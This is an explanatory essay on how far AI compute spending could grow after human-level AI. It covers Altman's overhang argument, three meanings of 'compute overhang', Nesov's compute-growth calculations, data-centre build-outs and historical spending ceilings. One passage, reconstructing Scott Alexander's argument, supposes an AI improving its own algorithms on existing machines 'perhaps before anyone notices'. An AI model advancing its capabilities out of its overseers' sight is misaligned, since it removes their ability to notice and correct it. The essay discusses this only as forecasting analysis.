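# Spending headroom: how fast computing power for AI could grow after human-level AI arrives

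## The question and the two opposite answers to it

Spending headroom is the maximum possible yearly spending on computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), divided by the yearly spending when human-level AI arrives. AI companies use computing power, or compute, to train new models, try out ideas and serve customers, and they measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means AI that can do practically all cognitive work about as well as a human professional. The ratio matters because much of AI companies' recent progress has come from buying more compute every year. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes this growth as the key physical trend behind progress at the frontier. If the growth has to stop soon after AGI arrives, improvement beyond the human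 level may be slower than the preceding years would suggest.

Forecasters call the period of rapid improvement around AGI the takeoff. Some mean the run-up to AGI, and others mean the time after it, when AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them. The same person may use the word both ways. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) about the takeoff "from the initial AGI to more powerful successor systems". In a later essay, quoted in *Thanks For the Memos*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started", although he said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was still ahead. Headroom is the growth in spending that is still possible when AGI arrives, so it matters mostly for the time after AGI.

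Suppose a firm can spend at most 100 units of money a year on compute, and has already raised its budget from 1 to 50 when it builds AGI. It can then double its budget only once, and any further gains have to come from chips that do more computation per dollar, better algorithms, or the firm growing richer, which would raise its limit. If it had built AGI on a budget of 2 instead, it could have increased its spending fiftyfold. If budgets double every year, spending can grow for one more year in the first case and for between five and six years in the second.

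The limit of 100 can change. If the firm waits a decade and becomes four times richer, the limit rises to 400, and a budget of 50 has room to grow eightfold. The ratio also measures only how far spending can rise, not how fast. A firm with plenty of money left may still have to wait years for others to build the chip factories and power plants it needs.

Does AGI leave more room for computing power to grow if it comes early or if it comes late? Two opposite answers have circulated since 2023. Altman gave one in his post, and a reader gave the other in the comments under a copy of it.

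### Altman's claim: early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely

Altman sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or far in the future and whether the takeoff after it is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was short timelines (little time left until AGI) with a slow takeoff. They thought so because short timelines seemed easier to combine with coordination between AI developers and more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

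Altman's argument about compute consists only of that clause. He did not define overhang or give any figures. He added a less reassuring qualification, that he expected the final stages of the transition to go pretty quickly even if it starts slowly.

Hadshar and Lintz, neither of whom worked at OpenAI, published a fuller version on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. They offered it as a charitable guess at the company's reasoning and said that neither of them fully accepted the conclusion. They conceded that the best future would combine a slow takeoff with a long wait beforehand, because a longer wait would give people more time before the takeoff without shortening it. Short timelines can therefore be preferable only if they make a slow takeoff more likely.

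Hadshar and Lintz give two reasons to believe in the link. The first is that coordination looks easier now than it may be later, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier. All of them were Western when Hadshar and Lintz wrote, most say they are concerned about the risks, and all use so much compute that they are easy to identify. This reason doesn't depend on headroom, since a few companies could agree to go slowly however much money they had left to spend.

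The other reason is that the overhang may be smaller now than it will be later. Hadshar and Lintz think this is plausible because the supply of compute could jump. A new computing technology might arrive, or the capital available for compute might increase suddenly. A ban on large training runs would also let unused capacity build up until the ban ended. AGI that arrives before any such jump would have less compute to use.

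Hurrying gives up time before AGI to gain time after it, so they also need the premise that time during the takeoff is worth more. They argue that safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems; governments, which tend to regulate in response to events, would have events to respond to; and ordinary people could get used to the technology while using it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had reviewed drafts of Altman's post, made the same point with numbers in a comment that a reader quoted under the post. He said that losing one year now to gain half a year later is an even trade if the later years are twice as valuable. In general, if hurrying takes away *L* years before AGI and adds *G* years to the takeoff, and a takeoff year is worth *w* ordinary ones, hurrying is worthwhile when *w* × *G* is greater than *L*.

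*G* is the weak term in that inequality, because if an early AGI does nothing to lengthen the takeoff, *G* is zero and the trade isn't worthwhile at any value of *w*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked through the same reasoning in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), doubted both terms. He was sceptical that using up time now gains time later. Safety researchers had also told him that existing systems already kept them fully occupied, which suggests that *w* is not far above one.

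### The objection: early AGI finds spending far from its limit

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* said they did not understand the overhang clause at all. They argued that companies still had room to increase their use of compute over the next few years, so if AGI came very soon, it would arrive before anyone was pushing the limits of compute. That seemed to the commenter to be the case in which the overhang is uncontroversially large. In the example of the firm with a limit of 100, an early AGI would arrive while the firm was still at 2.

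The premise was easy to grant in early 2023 but needs more care now. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide capital expenditure on AI, meaning company spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and the spending already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Before the boom, most people would have considered AGI in either 2024 or 2027 early, but the later date is much further into this rise. The objection is therefore much stronger for 2024 than for 2027, and how strong it is for 2027 depends on where the limit lies.

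Another reader suggested Altman meant that if everybody put off work on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. The commenter accepted the logic but pointed out that "ten years until AGI" could describe two different situations. Researchers could work throughout and take ten years because AGI is hard, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Hardware gets cheaper in both cases, but it gets ahead of the research that would use it only if work stops. If work continues, companies use each generation of chips as it appears, and AGI arrives late because it needed the additional compute and ideas.

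This distinction somewhat weakens Altman's claim that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely. The claim could be good advice to a company, because a decision to hurry might use up spare hardware and so slow the takeoff. But it could still be a bad prediction, because learning that AGI is near is evidence that it is easier to build than people thought, and in Tom Davidson's compute-based model of takeoff, easier AGI means a faster takeoff.

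### Three meanings of "compute overhang"

The commenter later suspected, reasonably, that Altman meant something else by the term. Writers on AI have given it at least three meanings.

The commenter used "overhang" to mean unused spending capacity. On this definition, an overhang exists to the degree that somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before developers have scaled up compute as far as they currently could. This could happen in two ways. Existing algorithms, with obvious adjustments, might be enough for AGI with an effort smaller than the Manhattan Project. Or they might not be enough, but a major insight within reach would make AGI possible at an affordable scale. Of the three meanings, this one is closest to spending headroom.

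Other people use "overhang" to mean accumulated hardware. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, describes a situation in which a lot of computing hardware already exists and its owners can divert it to powerful AI as soon as somebody writes the software. The first such system would then have a great many copies almost immediately. People who worry about a pause in AI development use a variant of this meaning, in which chips keep improving while a ban holds AI back. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looks for precedents outside AI and reports finding none.

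Hardware can accumulate in this way only if it is used for something other than advanced AI in the meantime. That was more true when graphics chips went mainly into games than it is today, when AI companies compete for chips and pay rising prices to rent them. But some hardware could still be diverted to advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Part of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds.

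In the remaining meaning, the hardware stays the same and the algorithms improve. The LessWrong reference entry *Computing Overhang* uses the term for when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than old ones, so AGI might need only a small fraction of the available machines. A comment under *Taboo "compute overhang"* applies the term to takeoff, defining it as the gap between how much intelligence people get out of the compute on which they first build AGI and how much the AGI gets out of the same compute after improving its own software a few times. The commenter thought it was straightforward that shorter timelines shrink this gap, and wondered whether Altman meant this gap.

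Alexander's reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning also depends on how much the algorithms can still be improved. He imagines an AI with an IQ of 200, somewhat smarter than any human, and a later one with an IQ of 1,000, and asks what would lengthen the time between them. If researchers have worked hard beforehand, they have already found the easy improvements, and the AI needs more compute to get much further. Compute grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on a computer needs a while to raise $1 billion for the next. If researchers have held back, the AI with an IQ of 200 can find the neglected improvements itself and reach 1,000 on the machines it already has, perhaps before anyone notices.

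The reasoning is consistent, but it depends on how much research people do before AGI rather than on when AGI arrives. Suppose developers reach AGI early by spending enormous sums on compute while their algorithms are still crude. They would have fewer machines than if they had reached it later, which limits what better software can do, but they would also have more improvements left to find. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

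Some of the contradiction arises because the arguments mean different things. Alexander's version depends on room for improvement in the algorithms. Hadshar and Lintz's points about advances in computing technology and about bans depend on accumulated hardware. The objection depends on unused spending capacity. An early AGI could quite easily arrive when there is little spare hardware but a great deal of unspent money. Altman and the commenter would then both be right about what each was describing.

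One disagreement remains that no definition will settle, because it is about quantities. The commenter thinks the gap between the firm's limit and its budget is widest early on, while budgets are small. Hadshar and Lintz allow that it may be widest later on, because they expect that the capital available for compute may jump at some point. Such a jump would increase spending capacity, so the firm's limit might rise from 100 to 400 faster than its budget does.

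### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

Within a year of the post, Altman's business plans were in tension with his argument. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely compared the report with the post in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He took the post to argue that the longer AGI takes, the cheaper and more abundant compute becomes, and the more of it people can use to improve the first AGI. If the first AGI needs nearly all the compute that money and technology allow, the shortage of chips slows further progress, and a project to make chips plentiful would remove that constraint.

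Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise the full sum, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. Under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the article, a reader quoted a blunter version of the charge, that nobody can multiply investment in hardware many times over and also cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to hurry.

Some commenters in the LessWrong thread on Lovely's article defended Altman. One argued that heavy investment before AGI makes the transition gentler, because systems slightly weaker than AGI will already be in use everywhere and will have left fewer easy openings for AGI to exploit. Another, who works on AI chips, distinguished between chips that sit idle and chips that go into AI clusters as soon as they are made. In this engineer's view, a true overhang would occur if investors ignored AI for twenty years while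 the cost of compute halved every two to three years, and then somebody happened to find the right algorithm. After eight halvings, compute would be 256 times cheaper, so $7 trillion worth would cost about $27 billion. Developers who use every new chip immediately would instead get a warning at each step as AI advances.

A third participant replied that the two worlds being compared should differ only in the chip project, with OpenAI unchanged, and that the world with the project then has more chips. The same person offered two thought experiments against any general rule that earlier AGI means a slower takeoff. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would last a day. If instead all of humanity hibernated for twenty years and then carried on, AGI would arrive twenty years later and the takeoff would be as fast as it would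 have been anyway. The speed depends on whether the scarcest input gets ahead of the others or falls behind them, not on the date itself. Most people who expect AGI to come from scaling up present methods think that chips are the scarcest input or a large part of it. On that view, a believer in slow takeoff should want more chip production least of all. The defender of investing in everything at once then admitted to having perhaps got carried away.

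The thread never quite distinguished spending on chips from building the factories (fabs) that make them. Money that companies spend on chips before AGI uses up spending headroom, moving the firm from 2 towards 50. The best argument for the chip plan is a related point from Hadshar and Lintz, that a leading company might do well to use up all the available overhang, even if AGI arrives earlier as a result, so that progress stays continuous. But fabs keep working after AGI arrives, so an industry with many more of them could produce compute faster just when Altman wanted things to go slowly. The plan would have left less room for spending to grow while letting that growth happen faster, so Lovely's complaint still holds, at least about speed.

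Lovely later commented in the thread that his article had aged well, because OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. In 2023 Altman had hoped that the shortage of compute would slow AI progress somewhat. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Altman went further and called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people.

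### What an answer requires

To decide between Altman's claim and the objection, one has to estimate four things.

- The ceiling on yearly spending comes first: how much companies, investors and governments could put into AI compute, and how far that sum would rise if AI made the economy itself grow faster. A late arrival leaves more room only if the ceiling rises faster than spending does.
- The present level of spending has to stand beside it, along with its rate of growth, because the estimate needs the level on the day AGI arrives. At current rates of growth a few years make a large difference.
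- Next is the speed of supply. Money turns into compute only after a lead time, the delay between ordering new capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, projects the growth of compute on the assumption that every further tenfold increase in the stock adds a year to that delay.
- Last comes the effect of compute on AI progress. If AGI can improve itself mainly by finding better algorithms, a low ceiling on spending may hardly slow it. Altman seems to have moved towards this view: in an interview that The Decoder reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said that the AI OpenAI uses internally was already speeding up its research, and that he now expected a faster takeoff than he had originally thought.

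## Splitting compute growth into its parts

AI companies get more compute each year partly because they spend more and partly because chips improve. How fast compute can grow once spending stops rising depends on how much each of these has contributed. In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) split the growth between the two and concluded that it would slow sharply at the end of the decade. A commenter split it differently and expected a milder slowdown.

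### The same compute, counted from money and from factories

Nesov calculates the compute a buyer gets as dollars spent, *S*, times price-performance, *p*, the amount of compute a dollar buys. The commenter instead multiplies the speed of each square millimetre of chip, *e*, by the chip area that the world's chip factories produce, *A*, and by the share of that area, *s*, that goes to the use in question. That use may be AI as a whole or a single training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

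compute = *S* × *p* = *e* × *A* × *s*

The two products are equal because the price of chip area cancels out. If a square millimetre costs *q* dollars, including its portion of the building and cabling, then spending is *q* × *A* × *s* and price-performance is *e* / *q*.

Suppose fabs make 1,000 units of chip area a year, a tenth of it goes to AI, and each unit of area provides one unit of compute. At $2 per unit of area, AI's 100 units of compute cost $200. A year later, fabs make the same total area, but AI's share has doubled and better designs get 1.3 units of compute from each unit of area, so AI gets 260 units of compute whatever the price of area. If the price is still $2, spending has doubled and price-performance has risen by 30%. If sellers have raised the price to $3, spending has tripled and price-performance has fallen by 13%.

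Even if a buyer has a lot of spending headroom, spending more may mostly push up prices. This happened to some extent in early 2026, when the hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30%. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI competing for scarce capacity.

### Reallocation and expansion

Some of these factors are shares, which can't exceed 100%. Reallocation raises a share by moving existing chips or factory capacity from other uses to AI. It is fast but can happen only once. Expansion, which means building new factories, data centres and power supply, is slower but can continue.

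A company can increase its research compute by reallocating chips internally. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If it had stopped serving customers entirely, it could have raised its research and training compute by about two thirds, the most that reallocation could provide.

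A company can also gain compute by using another company's chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from its competitor xAI. The deal greatly increased Anthropic's compute without changing the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the world's.

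Factory capacity is the remaining source. The commenter under Nesov's post estimated in 2025 that AI chips took up only 5–10% of capacity on the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips. If so, the supply of AI chips could have grown ten- to twentyfold without new fabs, at the expense of phones and laptops. Switching a production line to AI has a more lasting effect than switching an existing chip, because the line keeps adding to the stock of AI chips every year, even though the rate of production jumps only once.

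Lower profit margins can also give a one-time gain. Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make, while Google gets its own chips at close to cost. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e has about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, and part of that difference is margin. If competition removed the margin, each dollar would buy more compute, but there would then be no margin left to cut. If the fabs are already at full capacity, cheaper chips change who gets the compute without increasing the total.

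The remaining parts, chip area and chip design, are not limited by a share or a margin. Chip area can keep growing and chip design can keep improving for decades, as they have before, provided somebody keeps paying for new fabs and research.

### Nesov's calculation

Nesov compared the computers that developers used or were about to use to train their largest models. He measured speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, which are the basic arithmetic steps of a training run. Each run in the table lasts about three and a half months and uses 40% of the machine's theoretical speed.

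| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

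From 2022 to 2026 speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. To find the contribution of price-performance, Nesov compared the cost of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of one H100. In 2024 it was about $45,000. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 with everything around it but is two and a half times as fast, which brings the figure down to $22,000. Price-performance therefore doubled in two years, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. The cost of the whole system rose 2.35-fold a year over the same two years. (The two rates multiply to 3.3, a little under 3.55, because growth was faster between 2022 and 2024.)

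If the cost keeps rising at that rate, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the first sum borderline plausible but thought the second probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. He compared these sums with what technology giants earn by selling something mildly useful to nearly everyone, which is on the order of $100 billion a year. AI that replaced a good part of human work could bring in far more, since the world's wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

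Suppose that spending stops at $140 billion. Compute then grows only as fast as price-performance, 1.4-fold a year, and takes two years to double where it used to take under seven months. Between 2022 and 2028 it will have grown about 2,000-fold. The time needed to do that again is

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

which puts the second 2,000-fold gain at about 2050. Nesov expected it to achieve less than the first, too, because developers will have run out of new natural text to train on.

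He was describing a world in which AI disappoints investors. The same arithmetic applies if AGI arrives when spending is already at its ceiling and doesn't raise that ceiling. Compute would then grow 1.4-fold a year, because spending could not grow. If AGI arrived in 2028 and investors were willing to spend up to $770 billion, headroom would be 5.5, enough for two more years of growth at the old pace.

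### The replies

The commenter who estimated growth from factory output attributed 1.35-fold a year of recent growth to faster chips, 1.65-fold to producing more AI chips and 1.5-fold to giving a larger share of them to one training run. These multiply to about 3.3-fold a year, so the two methods agree on recent growth, though their forecasts differ. The commenter expects the share going to one training run to stop rising, growth in AI chip production to slow to 1.3-fold a year once AI has used up the spare capacity in existing fabs, and chip improvement to slow to 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and a 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

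The commenter suspected that shrinking margins explained the difference, because Nesov had held them fixed. Nesov calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $49,000 per chip, including $34,000 for the server. Even if 90% of the server's price were margin, removing it would cut the total cost by 62%. At 1.4-fold a year, that saving would account for 2.8 of the 22.6 years. A later comment put Nvidia's margin at only a quarter of the cost of a data centre, which would account for less than one year. If the margin disappeared before 2030, more of the growth would fall in the 2020s and the contrast with the years afterwards would be greater.

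Slow growth in spending mattered more. Nesov compared the largest projects of the dot-com boom, which cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, with what the largest technology companies could afford 25 years later, about $80 billion a year, or three to four times as much. He assumed that spending would rise similarly after 2028 and that a training system could use two years of a company's investment, so a 2050 system would cost $840 billion. This brought his date forward by five years, to 2045. On these assumptions, spending grows about 1.1-fold a year. Combined with gains in price-performance, this makes compute grow 1.54-fold a year, and the commenter agreed that the two forecasts now matched.

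Some caution about the match is warranted because Nesov had seen the 1.56 figure before making his adjustment, and the commenter had wondered whether that figure was too optimistic.

Nesov also expected growth to be less smooth than the 1.1 figure suggests, with bankruptcies and "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower base.

Another commenter suggested that price-performance might almost stop improving if AI chip sales stopped growing. Chips get better because companies spend ever more on research, and AI chip sales increasingly fund that research, so flat sales would mean a flat research budget. Nesov answered that the trend had lasted for decades although nobody could say in advance what would sustain it, and that research done in the 2020s might produce gains in the 2030s. The commenter conceded that phone sales might fund some of the research.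 Still, the commenter seems right that flat sales would slow the improvement. If price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year and spending stayed flat, a 2,000-fold gain in compute would take over 40 years.

Recent data point the other way, at least while spending is booming. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, Nesov's 22.6 years would shorten to 19. But the improvement was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about 100% a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, so the average depends heavily on the period chosen. It also excludes the cost of buildings and power equipment.

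Slower compute growth would take a while to slow AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also expected compute growth to slow by around 2029. A commenter under Nesov's post thought that progress would then not slow noticeably until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn to use much larger machines and don't immediately run out of ideas for better algorithms when the compute for testing them stops growing. The same person guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both their compute and their hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed. If AGI arrived just as spending reached its limit, fast progress could therefore continue for a few years, although AIs doing research much faster than people might exhaust the remaining gains sooner.

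### What companies had built by the end of 2026

The system Nesov expected for 2026 now exists. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Texas site at the equivalent of 1.02 million H100s, within about 10% of his figure, and estimates that the last two of the site's eight buildings began operating around 1 November 2026. The site cost $31.2 billion, somewhat above his range of $22–28 billion. That is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with the $22,000 he expected, though the two estimates may not cover quite the same things.

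Nesov was less accurate about the training run. A run of three and a half months on the complete site could not finish before February 2027. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov's 2026 system allows. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so there may have been larger runs.

The record for the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is close to Nesov's rate. His 2028 system looks less likely. It would equal about 15 million H100s, while the largest site Epoch AI expects by the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would equal 3.7 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that OpenAI's next large site in Texas will equal 3.6 million H100s and cost $53 billion, and Epoch AI expects it to be finished at the end of 2028. That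 is twice as much compute per dollar as Abilene after two years, as Nesov assumed, but only 1.7 times the spending, when he assumed 5.5 times. Nesov himself wrote in the comments that there wasn't enough talk of five-gigawatt sites to be sure of seeing one in 2028.

The shortfall doesn't mean the money has run out. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts more than ten gigawatts of capacity in 2027, spread over many sites. When OpenAI dropped its plan to enlarge Abilene, it moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site. A developer could also link several sites for one training run, but this is uncommon so far, and nobody is known to have done it for the largest runs.

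### Common mistakes with growth figures

The compute used in the largest training runs and the world's total AI compute grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the first has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and the second about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest runs can outpace the total only by taking a larger share of it, and the ratio of the two rates, 1.5, happens to match the commenter's estimate of how fast that share was rising. If the fivefold trend were extended far enough, a single run would need more chips than exist.

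People also confuse yearly purchases of compute with the total stock. If a company buys 1, 3 and then 9 units in successive years, it owns 13. If it then keeps buying 9 a year, its stock grows by 69%, 41% and 29% over the next three years. A ceiling on spending therefore slows the stock's growth gradually. Nesov's training systems behave more like purchases, because developers build each one new, so a ceiling slows their growth at once. Epoch AI found that the compute in newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth in the stock has since been slowing too, and was 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* covers. Chips also have to be installed before they can be used. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running.

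Dollars, chips and compute also measure different things. Networking equipment accounts for 15–20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI has to subtract it before estimating the number of chips. Building costs vary even more. A typical data centre costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt excluding chips, but the developer of Abilene put its cost at $19.2 billion including gas power plants, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Compute can also grow faster than the number of chips. Shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but their combined compute doubled because the newer chips were faster. Analysts therefore convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100.

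Adding AI companies' compute bills to cloud companies' capital expenditure would also count rented chips twice. For example, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Anthropic rents most of its chips from companies such as Amazon and Google, which had already recorded buying those chips as capital expenditure.

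## Estimating the ceiling on AI spending and the distance to it

Nesov doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion for a training system in 2030, since a technology giant earns only around $100 billion a year. By late 2026 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta each planned to invest well over $100 billion within the year. A company's current earnings are therefore only a loose guide to what it may spend, and forecasters have instead estimated the ceiling from trends, national income, history and the value of the work AI might do.

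### What companies spend now

At the end of October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up what those four companies had told investors they would spend in 2026 and got $720–740 billion. Their spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. The market research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further rise of 60% (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

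In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that output in 2026 would be $128 trillion for the world and $32.64 trillion for the US, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

| Capital expenditure | Amount | Share of world GDP | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 0.57% | 2.2% |
| Nine cloud providers, 2026 | $957 billion | 0.75% | 2.9% |
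| Nine cloud providers, 2027 | over $1.5 trillion | 1.1% | 4.5% |

The last row assumes that world output grows 4.4% and US output 3% in dollar terms in 2027. The world figure is from the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). The comparison with US GDP only gives a sense of scale, since the companies build and sell worldwide.

Some of this money doesn't go to AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. The totals also omit smaller builders. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, puts the 2025 spending of xAI and four smaller owners of data centres at $38 billion. These two errors partly offset each other, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1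 trillion on data centres in 2026, so $957 billion is a fair approximation of the world total.

*Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that a narrower measure, US spending on AI compute alone, grew faster, by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. The newsletter *Import AI 459* gives the study's figures as $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Counting only AI compute therefore gives a larger estimate of the headroom, but that headroom will also shrink faster.

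### Extending a trend until the bill is absurd

A crude way to estimate the ceiling is to extend the growth in compute until nobody could pay for it. *AI and Compute* (2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, extends the trend from 2012 to 2018, when the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months. CSET calculated that if this continued, a single model would cost as much as US GDP by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the date would move only to May 2027, because the trend increases compute tenfold about every eleven months.

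June 2026 has passed, and OpenAI's entire Abilene site cost $31.2 billion, about a thousandth of US GDP. CSET had expected the trend to break and suspected that it already had. The method gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but not the level of spending at which it will. If the nine cloud providers' spending kept doubling every year, it would equal world output in early 2034. At 60% growth a year, it would do so around the end of 2037. Nobody believes spending will get that high, but growth could stop at any level below it.

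CSET's view of what counts as expensive is also out of date. It called $2 billion for one model "a very high sticker price", though within the means of a nation-state, but the four largest US investors together now spend more than that every day.

### Capping spending at a share of GDP

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. For this she needed a limit on what anyone would pay. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her reasoning. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6% over its four peak years. That is 0.3% and 0.9% a year. Cotra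 assumed that compute for a single training run could cost at most about 1% of the largest country's GDP, which would be $326 billion in 2026. (Davidson's takeoff model has a limit about four times as high, 1% of world GDP.)

Cotra also estimated how quickly a company could get there. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion or more in cash at the end of 2019 and were worth close to $1 trillion each. She thought they might borrow 10–50% of their market value for a promising enough project. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run. From this she guessed that a company could spend $100 billion on the final run by 2040. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises her forecast as spending that doubles every two years after 2025, when she expected a run to cost $1 billion.

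Cotra's path has held up well so far. If the equipment at Abilene lasts four years, a three-and-a-half-month run on the whole site uses up 7% of its life, or about $2.3 billion. Her path gives $2 billion for 2027. Actual spending may be above her path by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of that year will have $200 billion of hardware, so a run of the same length would cost about $15 billion, compared with just under $6 billion on Cotra's path. That $15 billion would be about 4% of her cap.

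Other forecasters did worse. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Spending had passed that amount before Hadshar published the comparison. Many forecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while Cotra had asked what companies and countries could afford.

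Her cap covers only one training run, but headroom concerns all spending on AI compute. The nine cloud providers already spend almost three times her cap, because they serve customers and supply many developers. By her ratio, a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final training run, so a single developer whose final run reached the cap would spend 2–10% of US GDP on the project, or roughly $0.7–3.3 trillion.

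### Railways, Apollo and war

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected larger precedents in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* (2024), from his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) gives figures for the two government programmes. Wachter and Wachter give figures for telecommunications.

| Episode | Share of GDP in a year | Same share of US GDP in 2026 |
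|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| NASA during Apollo, peak | 0.8% | $260 billion |
| US telecommunications, late-1990s peak | 1.5% | $490 billion |
| British railways, average for 1841–1850 | 4% | $1.3 trillion |
| US borrowing in the Second World War, average over four years | 15% | $4.9 trillion |

AI investment had passed the first two by 2025 and passed the third in 2026. In inflation-adjusted dollars, the gap is even wider. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013, compared with about $36 billion for the whole Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. Government science projects are therefore no longer much use for setting a ceiling, and show only what governments chose to pay for one goal.

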